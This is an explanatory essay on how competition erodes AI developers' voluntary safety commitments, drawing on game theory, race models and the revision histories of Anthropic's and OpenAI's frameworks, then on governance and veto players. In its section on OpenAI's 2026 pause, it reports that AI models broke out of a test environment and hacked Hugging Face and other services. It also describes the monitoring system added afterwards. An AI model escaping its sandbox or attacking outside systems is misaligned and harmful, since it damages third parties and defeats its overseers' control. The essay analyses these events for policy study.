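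## How competition wears down voluntary safety commitments

The SEC could stop brokers from competing by skipping trading checks because its rule applied to every broker. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have mostly written their own safety rules. Each developer can change its own rules, and one that keeps an expensive rule may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Two firms and a penalty

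Suppose the payments firm has one competitor of the same size, which also uses an AI agent to pay its bills. Each firm decides whether to keep human review. The table gives their yearly profits in units of €100,000, with the payments firm's first.

| | Competitor keeps review | Competitor drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm drops review | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If only one of two competing firms drops human review, it saves two salaries, pays its suppliers sooner and gets better prices from them, so it takes business from the other firm. If both drop it, neither has an advantage. Competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and both pay for the errors nobody catches.

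The finance director can work out her best choice without knowing what the competitor will do. If the competitor keeps review, her firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the competitor drops review, her firm earns 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. Game theorists call dropping review a dominant strategy because it earns more in either case. The competitor's director reasons the same way, so both firms drop review and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping it.

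Now suppose that a firm without review is caught with probability d and pays a penalty F. Dropping review then costs d·F on average. The director gains exactly 1 by dropping review whatever her competitor does, so she does better to keep it whenever d·F exceeds 1. If d is 0.25, F must exceed 4, or €400,000, which is everything she could earn in a year if she dropped review and her competitor kept it. If more inspections raise d to 0.5, a penalty just above €200,000 is enough.

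When a company breaks a voluntary safety commitment, customers may leave, staff may resign, or newspapers may report the broken promise. This damage to its reputation is often the only penalty, and it depends on outsiders noticing.

Firms that compete for many years can also punish each other. Each could keep review for as long as the other does, and drop it for good once it catches the other cheating. A firm that cheated would earn 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If a firm values next year's profit at δ times this year's, cheating doesn't pay as long as 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. Almost any established business meets that condition. But if the competitor takes five years to notice, δ has to be at least 0.80. And if a firm believes that whoever builds very powerful AI first will win for good, later years hardly count, so the threat of lower profits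 in those years does little to deter cheating.

### A race with one winner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied that situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the most progress wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

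A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n·e), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A large μ means more safety, because cutting corners then does little to help a team win.

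If every team's skill is public, only the top two teams matter. Δ is the leader's advantage in skill, s is the chance that the leader's AI will be safe, and e is the fraction of a safe win's value that the runner-up loses if the leader wins instead. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ because that is the chance its own AI will be safe. It stays behind only if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety within that limit to stay ahead, and in a close race the limit is very low.

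With μ set to 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's skill is known | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Surprisingly, teams that learn they are nearly level have more to gain from cutting a small amount of safety. The information in this model is about skill, however, and information about safeguards could have the opposite effect because it raises the chance d of catching a firm that drops them. The model is therefore a reason to be cautious about publishing who is ahead, but not about letting outsiders inspect safeguards.

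Several of the model's assumptions are weak, so its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, that teams can't make agreements or respond when a rival cuts safety, and that no government can intervene. In the model, safety only slows a team down, whereas a real developer may win customers by being reliable, or lose months after an accident. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk each precaution removes. Real developers know so little about this that they argue about whether an AI model is dangerous at all.

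Enmity may be the most useful idea in the model, because a team can have high enmity just by believing that its rivals would handle the technology badly, even if it doesn't dislike them.

### The first pause commitment

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

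Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If it could not have the safeguards ready in time, it would pause development and deployment. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate protection.

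The commitment had an exception from the start. The 2023 version said Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, set a much weaker condition, which could be met in any close race. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

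Anthropic also loosened smaller rules that it had found hard to meet. Anthropic (2026) discloses in its record of changes to the policy that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Both changes were small and publicly documented, and the extra time for testing may well have been sensible, but in each case Anthropic relaxed a rule that it had to meet itself.

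### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (24 February 2026) removed the language that implied a pause. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, so the policy now covers only the next level of capability. It turned a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation to the whole industry, along with most of the safeguards for more dangerous future models. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

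Anthropic kept the safeguards already in use. It still commits to at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also kept the officer who oversees compliance, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and the yearly outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals, which the company calls ambitious but does not treat as binding. The reports, due every three to six months, estimate the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. They cover models used only inside the company if those models add significant risk. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

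Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. In the two-firm game, firms that each promise to keep review unless the other drops it can both keep it indefinitely, while firms that each promise to restore review once the other does can both wait indefinitely.

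Anthropic's promise to match competitors could break such a deadlock, because if even one developer improved its safeguards, Anthropic would have to try to follow. How well this works depends on who judges whether the costs are comparable, and at present Anthropic does.

Later revisions have been narrower. Version 3.1, in April, stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, a freedom it already had under 3.0 and would have without any policy. Version 3.2 added some oversight by the trust that helps govern the company, and 3.3 adjusted the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It still opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

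### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing its staff to build better filters against dangerous requests and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

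One obstacle was that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It is hard to justify a costly pause on that kind of evidence, or to persuade a competitor to join one.

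Anthropic also cites a political climate that favours growth and competitiveness over regulation, and safeguards that may be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND's highest security level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

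All this rests on a collective-action argument. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers went ahead, those developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research, so the world might end up less safe. In the race model, Anthropic has a high e, meaning that it considers a rival's win much worse than its own.

The argument is coherent, and the two-firm game shows why a unilateral promise puts a firm at a disadvantage. The argument's weakness is that every developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can use it as a reason to keep going, and if they all do, nobody pauses. It also holds only if a pause would be long enough to change who leads. A year could be long enough, but two weeks probably would not be.

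The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The thresholds were vague enough to make such a declaration easy to avoid. Clerks who earn a bonus for speed have the same incentive, because they too judge whether there is a problem and lose out if they find one.

### Is an honest retreat better than an unkept promise?

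Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why and offered something else. They prefer the last option, and say honesty about constraints is better than commitments "that won't be followed in practice".

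They still have serious criticisms. They argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The promise had raised F in the game, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it admits in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and then justifies going ahead.

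A pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have meant giving up revenue. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's change to weaken their own commitments without adding reports of their own. They point out that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. Anthropic could also have made more unconditional promises that cost little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It now sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and outsiders review its reports only in narrow circumstances.

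The effect on trust is harder to assess. Many people thought Anthropic's commitment to pause was binding, and the company did not correct them. Some now discount its new commitments. Williams and Freund are less troubled, partly because they never thought a pause was likely and partly because the exception had always made the commitment conditional.

Their preference for honesty seems right if the old promise no longer had any force, because customers, staff and legislators who rely on a false promise may not arrange other protection. But a promise that a company would probably break can still do some good if breaking it is embarrassing. If the old commitment gave even a one-in-ten chance of a pause before a catastrophic release, it had some value. Reports would have to create enough pressure to make up for its loss, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

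### What developers may do when a rival is careless

A competitor clause lets a developer relax or tighten its safeguards according to what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the more detailed examples. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

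The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does stop OpenAI from undercutting the rival. However, it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer with a capable model. Suppose safeguards are scored out of ten, and OpenAI and two competitors are all at eight. If a newcomer releases a comparable model at two, OpenAI could drop to three and still satisfy the condition. The requirement not to increase overall risk should limit the fall, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement, and it can more easily argue that one more model adds little risk once a dangerous one is already available.

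Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. As part of the ordinary procedure for deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its internal safety group must consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework's duty to announce a change applies to the formal clause, so a careless competitor could influence an ordinary release without any announcement.

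Google DeepMind's approach is closer to Anthropic's current one. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they do much less good if only some developers adopt them. It adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. It does not include OpenAI's conditions about confirming, announcing or staying more protective than the rival.

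Of the three, OpenAI's clause gives outsiders the most to check. They could ask which rival OpenAI had in mind, what evidence it had and how its own safeguards compared. A company that says only that adoption "may depend" on others can put off a safeguard for years without technically breaking its word.

### Looser texts and actual safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both narrowed their policies in places. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category with lighter duties, explaining that building such weapons requires rare material and classified knowledge. Ten months later, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its policy, along with its references to cyberattacks, and gave no explanation. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Removing the references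 to cyberattacks looks strange in hindsight, since hacking by AI models became the industry's most pressing safety problem that summer.

Comparing versions of a policy can't establish that competition caused such deletions, because developers also revise their policies when they learn something new. OpenAI's 2025 revision made AI that improves itself a separate tracked risk, and Anthropic's version 3.0 added the risk that a model might sabotage the training of its successors. The texts also don't show what companies do. Anthropic, for example, weakened its promises about the future without lowering any safeguard it had in place.

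Which commitments a company gives up is a better clue to the influence of competition. Anthropic made its most expensive commitments, the pause and protection against state hackers, conditional. Its additions were mostly reporting, which costs far less. One would expect this pattern from competitive pressure, and Anthropic has openly said that competition was a reason.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

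In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily stopped training Astra, a valuable unreleased model, which shows that competition does not always override a leading developer's safety concerns. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then found that Astra, which had no part in the hack, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

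| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, right after the hack | Stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| Dates not given | Paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
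| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the company fairly quickly restored a more limited way of executing code. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that product work, most research and most releases continued as before. The large run was on hold for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August, and probably longer, but OpenAI did not say when the hold began. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

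OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" without giving a dollar amount, but it says the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine. That is slightly too high, because if 100 units of computing power go to the models and 20 to the monitor, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. A rival with the same hardware and no monitoring could still run its models 20% more, which is a considerable advantage in a close race.

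The money also pays for some human oversight. Software checks the models' internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. As at a default-block gate, the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

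OpenAI had not been running this kind of monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards the company then used for customers would probably have prevented the hack, but it had not applied them to its own research.

### Why OpenAI stopped

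The Preparedness Framework does not appear to have prompted the two-week pause, although the finding about Astra and the news of the pause came within two weeks of each other. OpenAI links the pause to the Hugging Face hack and says that it used the time to strengthen its training systems. The slowdown had also started before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

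The framework better explains what OpenAI did about Astra itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the framework's definition of Critical, which includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The next day's restrictions applied to Astra by name, although it had not hacked anyone. Without a threshold written in advance, OpenAI would have had less reason to restrict a model that had done no harm. For the large training run, OpenAI mentions both the hack and the evidence about Astra, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

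Read strictly, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" once a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. It could reply, perhaps fairly, that the model had not yet received the rating on 7 August, or that the new requirements already specified those safeguards. But the required halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies the safeguards, so the company can end it without anyone else's consent.

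OpenAI also missed its own deadline for updating the framework. In 2025, it expected to make the update before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it still described the revision as future work, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical. The company's precautions were getting stricter in practice, but its written policy had fallen behind its models.

The remaining explanation for the pauses is outside pressure. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. Pachocki signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the letter was a reaction to the escapes, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs.

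Politicians were also putting pressure on OpenAI. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the US congressman's website, mentions growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. TechSpot speculates about how much a threat by Senator Bernie Sanders influenced OpenAI, but the post it links to is dated 10 August, three days after OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Still, a company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it can restrain itself, so pressure may have affected how much OpenAI stopped and how openly it talked about doing so.

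The hack is the best explanation for the slowdown as a whole. It came first, and OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately afterwards. Before July, staff could underestimate the risk of an escape. After the hack, a second escape would have angered customers, legislators and the victims much more, so F had risen. The written threshold was supposed to trigger a slowdown, but the slowdown came only after other companies' systems had been hacked.

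### What the pause says about competition

According to Fortune, Anthropic also paused some training that summer, half a year after dropping its commitment to do so. A developer can evidently pause without having promised to. When two rivals slow down at about the same time, neither loses much ground to the other, which makes the decision easier for both. In the two-firm game, their payoffs move from 1 each towards 3 each.

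Fortune describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers. Competition can therefore favour precautions for a while, if customers and the public are paying attention. Outside researchers quoted by eWeek doubted that one company's slowdown would change much, because competition is so intense.

The pauses do not refute the theory, because they were small sacrifices compared with what a safety framework might one day require. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed a release, and as of 1 September it planned to make Astra available soon. Nobody has tested whether a developer would hold back a finished model for a year while its rivals sold theirs. Anthropic made its pause commitment with that kind of situation in mind, but withdrew it before one arose.

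OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company eventually wants these documents to resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Such a rule would require a review before training could continue, at the stage where stopping is most expensive. It would bind OpenAI more firmly than the 2025 framework did only if someone other than OpenAI could reject the documents.

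## When those in charge remove oversight, and how power over it can be divided

OpenAI's difficulty with its proposed safety documents is an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the person making it keeps the power to break it, and whoever can create an oversight body can usually abolish it. If the payments firm's finance director sets up her review team by memo, she can disband it the same way. She may be sincere today, but next year the firm may be short of cash or somebody else may have her job.

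The usual remedy is to require someone else's consent before those in charge can remove oversight. Governments have tried this for centuries, and a few AI companies have begun to copy it.

### Kings who could not borrow

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied the problem in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings needed money for wars and were strong enough to take it. They forced wealthy subjects to lend, repaid late or not at all, and dismissed judges who ruled against them. A king could promise to do better, but lending to him was still risky because nobody was powerful enough to hold him to it.

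After the revolution of 1688, the crown could not raise taxes without Parliament, and it soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Many members of Parliament came from the classes that lent the government money, so a king who wanted to default needed the consent of people who would lose by it. Giving up these powers let the crown borrow far more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

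North and Weingast argue that the same rule has different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it. Who holds the veto also matters, because Parliament's consent protected lenders best when its majority wanted them repaid. David Stasavage argued in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party closer to its lenders, controlled Parliament.

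### Counting vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis put this in general terms in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change the existing arrangement. Change generally gets harder with more veto players and as their preferences move apart. Adding a veto player who wants the same things as an existing one does not make change harder.

Suppose the finance director has a 20% chance each year of abolishing payment review. The chance that review survives five years is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. Now suppose the head of internal audit must agree, and independently has a 20% chance each year of wanting to abolish it. The chance that both want to abolish it in any given year is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the chance that review survives five years rises to 0.96⁵, or 82%.

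Most of that improvement depends on the two women deciding independently, but they read the same accounts, and a bad year may frighten them both. If the head of audit would agree to 60% of the director's attempts, the yearly chance of removal is 12%. If one investor can replace either of them, the chance returns to 20%.

| Who must agree to removal | Yearly chance of removal | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years |
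|---|---|---|---|
| One office | 20% | 33% | 1% |
| Two offices under one investor | 20% | 33% | 1% |
| Two offices under the same pressures | 12% | 53% | 8% |
| Two independent offices | 4% | 82% | 44% |
| Three independent offices | 0.8% | 96% | 85% |

These figures cover formal removal only, not approval fatigue or bypass.

Veto players also protect whatever is already in place, so it matters whether review continues or lapses by default. Suppose review lapses every year unless both women renew it. If each still favours review four years in five, they both renew it with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and it survives five renewals with probability 11%. With the same opinions, review had an 82% chance of surviving when both had to agree to end it.

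### Limits that people defend together

A veto is only another rule, and a powerful enough person can ignore it. In Barry Weingast's model of this problem, from *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), a ruler respects limits when enough citizens would resist a breach together, and each citizen resists only if she expects others to join her.

In the payments firm, two large suppliers might each expect to lose €30,000 a year to misdirected payments if review ends. Either can threaten to stop deliveries, which would lose it €10,000 in business, but the director will keep review only if both make the threat. A supplier therefore loses €10,000 if both threaten, €40,000 if it threatens alone, and €30,000 if it does nothing. It should make the threat only if it thinks the chance that the other will join is above one in three.

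Two outcomes are stable. Either both suppliers expect resistance, so the director leaves review alone and nobody loses anything, or both expect silence and she abolishes it. Weingast argued that constitutions help people reach the better outcome by telling them in advance what counts as a breach. "A person approves every payment" makes a breach easy to recognize, whereas the suppliers could spend months disagreeing about what "appropriate human oversight" means. The director might also offer one supplier faster payment for staying quiet, much as rulers in Weingast's model divide their opponents.

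### OpenAI's board

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees acted together against the board that oversaw the company. The nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

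The employees could coordinate because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many owned a stake in OpenAI that a collapse would have wiped out. The board had not identified a clear breach that its possible supporters could rally around. A law firm that later reviewed the events attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore a good test of whether a board can use its strongest power when staff and investors oppose it, but not of safety oversight.

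Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The first plan would have ended all nonprofit oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI could not easily do this alone. US states supervise charities, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the plan in court. In its agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) cites its attorney general's responsibility for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI revised the plan to leave the nonprofit in control, and after more than a year of investigation, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection on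 28 October 2025. California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the original plan, reports that the two attorneys general won 20 concessions from OpenAI. The new company's directors must put the charitable mission before shareholders' interests in decisions on safety and security, and the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The critics still consider the new structure contrary to OpenAI's mission, but call it a substantial improvement on the first proposal. OpenAI could not replace the attorneys general, and they got more from it than its own board had managed to defend in 2023.

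The nonprofit's own independence is less certain. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the nonprofit must have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee. The others may sit on both boards. If most of them do, the same people would be checking their own decisions, as with the two offices under one investor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the critic Robert Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's brief dismissal might count as an attempt to do so.

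OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance. This makes it harder to remove oversight quietly, but it is weaker than a veto, because an attorney general who objects to a change still needs legal grounds and staff to fight it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial stake in the company a say in running it. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and the company designed this power to grow until they could elect a majority of the board. In a calculation of how likely oversight is to survive, such a trust could count as a second office with independent preferences.

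However, Anthropic's 2023 announcement describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust's powers grow. Anthropic defended the arrangement as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental design, which is reasonable. How much protection remains depends on who holds the voting shares, because a few large investors could form a supermajority far more easily than a thousand shareholders with different interests.

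The trust has less power over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy than over the board. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees can object to a change, such as the removal of the pause commitment, but the policy gives them no vote. They can influence the result later through the directors they elect.

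The trust does have a veto at one important point. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve a Risk Report and decide whether development or deployment goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Competition makes that argument tempting, so it is a good place to require further approval. But the responsible scaling officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and these could include whether the case relies on the argument heavily enough to require that approval.

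Anthropic has also made one form of oversight easy to start. The company must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and significant redactions hide information that an outside researcher would need. The responsible scaling officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide alone that the redactions are significant. If each independently had a 20% chance of flagging a significant redaction, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. Dividing power protects oversight best when any one party can start a check but several must agree to stop it.

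According to the policy, once AI can automate much of AI research, developers will probably need controls or monitoring that prevent even the chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff may use the models. This is a recommendation to the whole industry, not a commitment by Anthropic.

Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. Logs may reveal what a chief executive did, but they don't stop her, and their value depends on whether someone with power over her reads them. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were entitled to completely unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic then narrowed that group to at least 200 employees. Its reason was sound, since some of the material is sensitive and the company is growing fast, but the change also means that fewer people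 can recognise a breach and act on it together.

### Inspectors general

Governments have written much stronger protections into law, and some of those protections have failed. US inspectors general audit federal agencies from the inside and report to both the agency's head and Congress. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email with immediate effect, citing changing priorities.

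Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals broke the law, but she refused to reinstate them because the president could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

Congress had required 30 days' notice but had not given itself the power to block the president's decision. Notice can help if legislators, courts or the public are ready to use the time. Here the president skipped it and faced no penalty that would deter him from doing so again. A legal protection needs a remedy for violations as well as a rule, and the court thought the only useful remedy in this case would be pointless.

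### Commissioners

Members of independent commissions had more protection from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces about 80 consumer protection and competition laws, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal.

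On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion holds that people who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. It quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". This is a serious argument against insulated overseers of any kind, because voters who dislike what an independent commission does may have nobody to vote out.

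The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of commissions that exercise executive power from being fired without cause. That power includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court. If a US commission had those powers over AI developers, the president could probably fire its members without cause. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* argued that the history was much less clear than the majority claimed, and that the ruling would cause chaos by leaving the status of many other officials unsettled.

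The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it let Governor Lisa Cook stay in office while the courts consider whether the president had cause to remove her. Roberts wrote that the opposite result would make her protection "little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia. The Court based the exception on the bank's distinct history. The bank also differs from the FTC because a large group of lenders could immediately demand higher interest if they thought a president had taken control of the bank.

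The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require quorums, which stop a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes. On a five-member commission where the president's party holds three seats, a four-vote rule means at least one minority member must agree. But if the president dismisses the two minority members and leaves their seats empty, the commission cannot reach four votes and so cannot act.

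A commission with too many empty seats to act can still protect people if AI developers need its approval before they release a model. The developers have to wait, and they will press the president to fill the seats. If they can instead release models unless the commission objects, they can carry on without oversight, and a president who wants less regulation has a reason to leave the seats empty.

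### The Pentagon and a supplier's veto

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over limits the company had set on the government's use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

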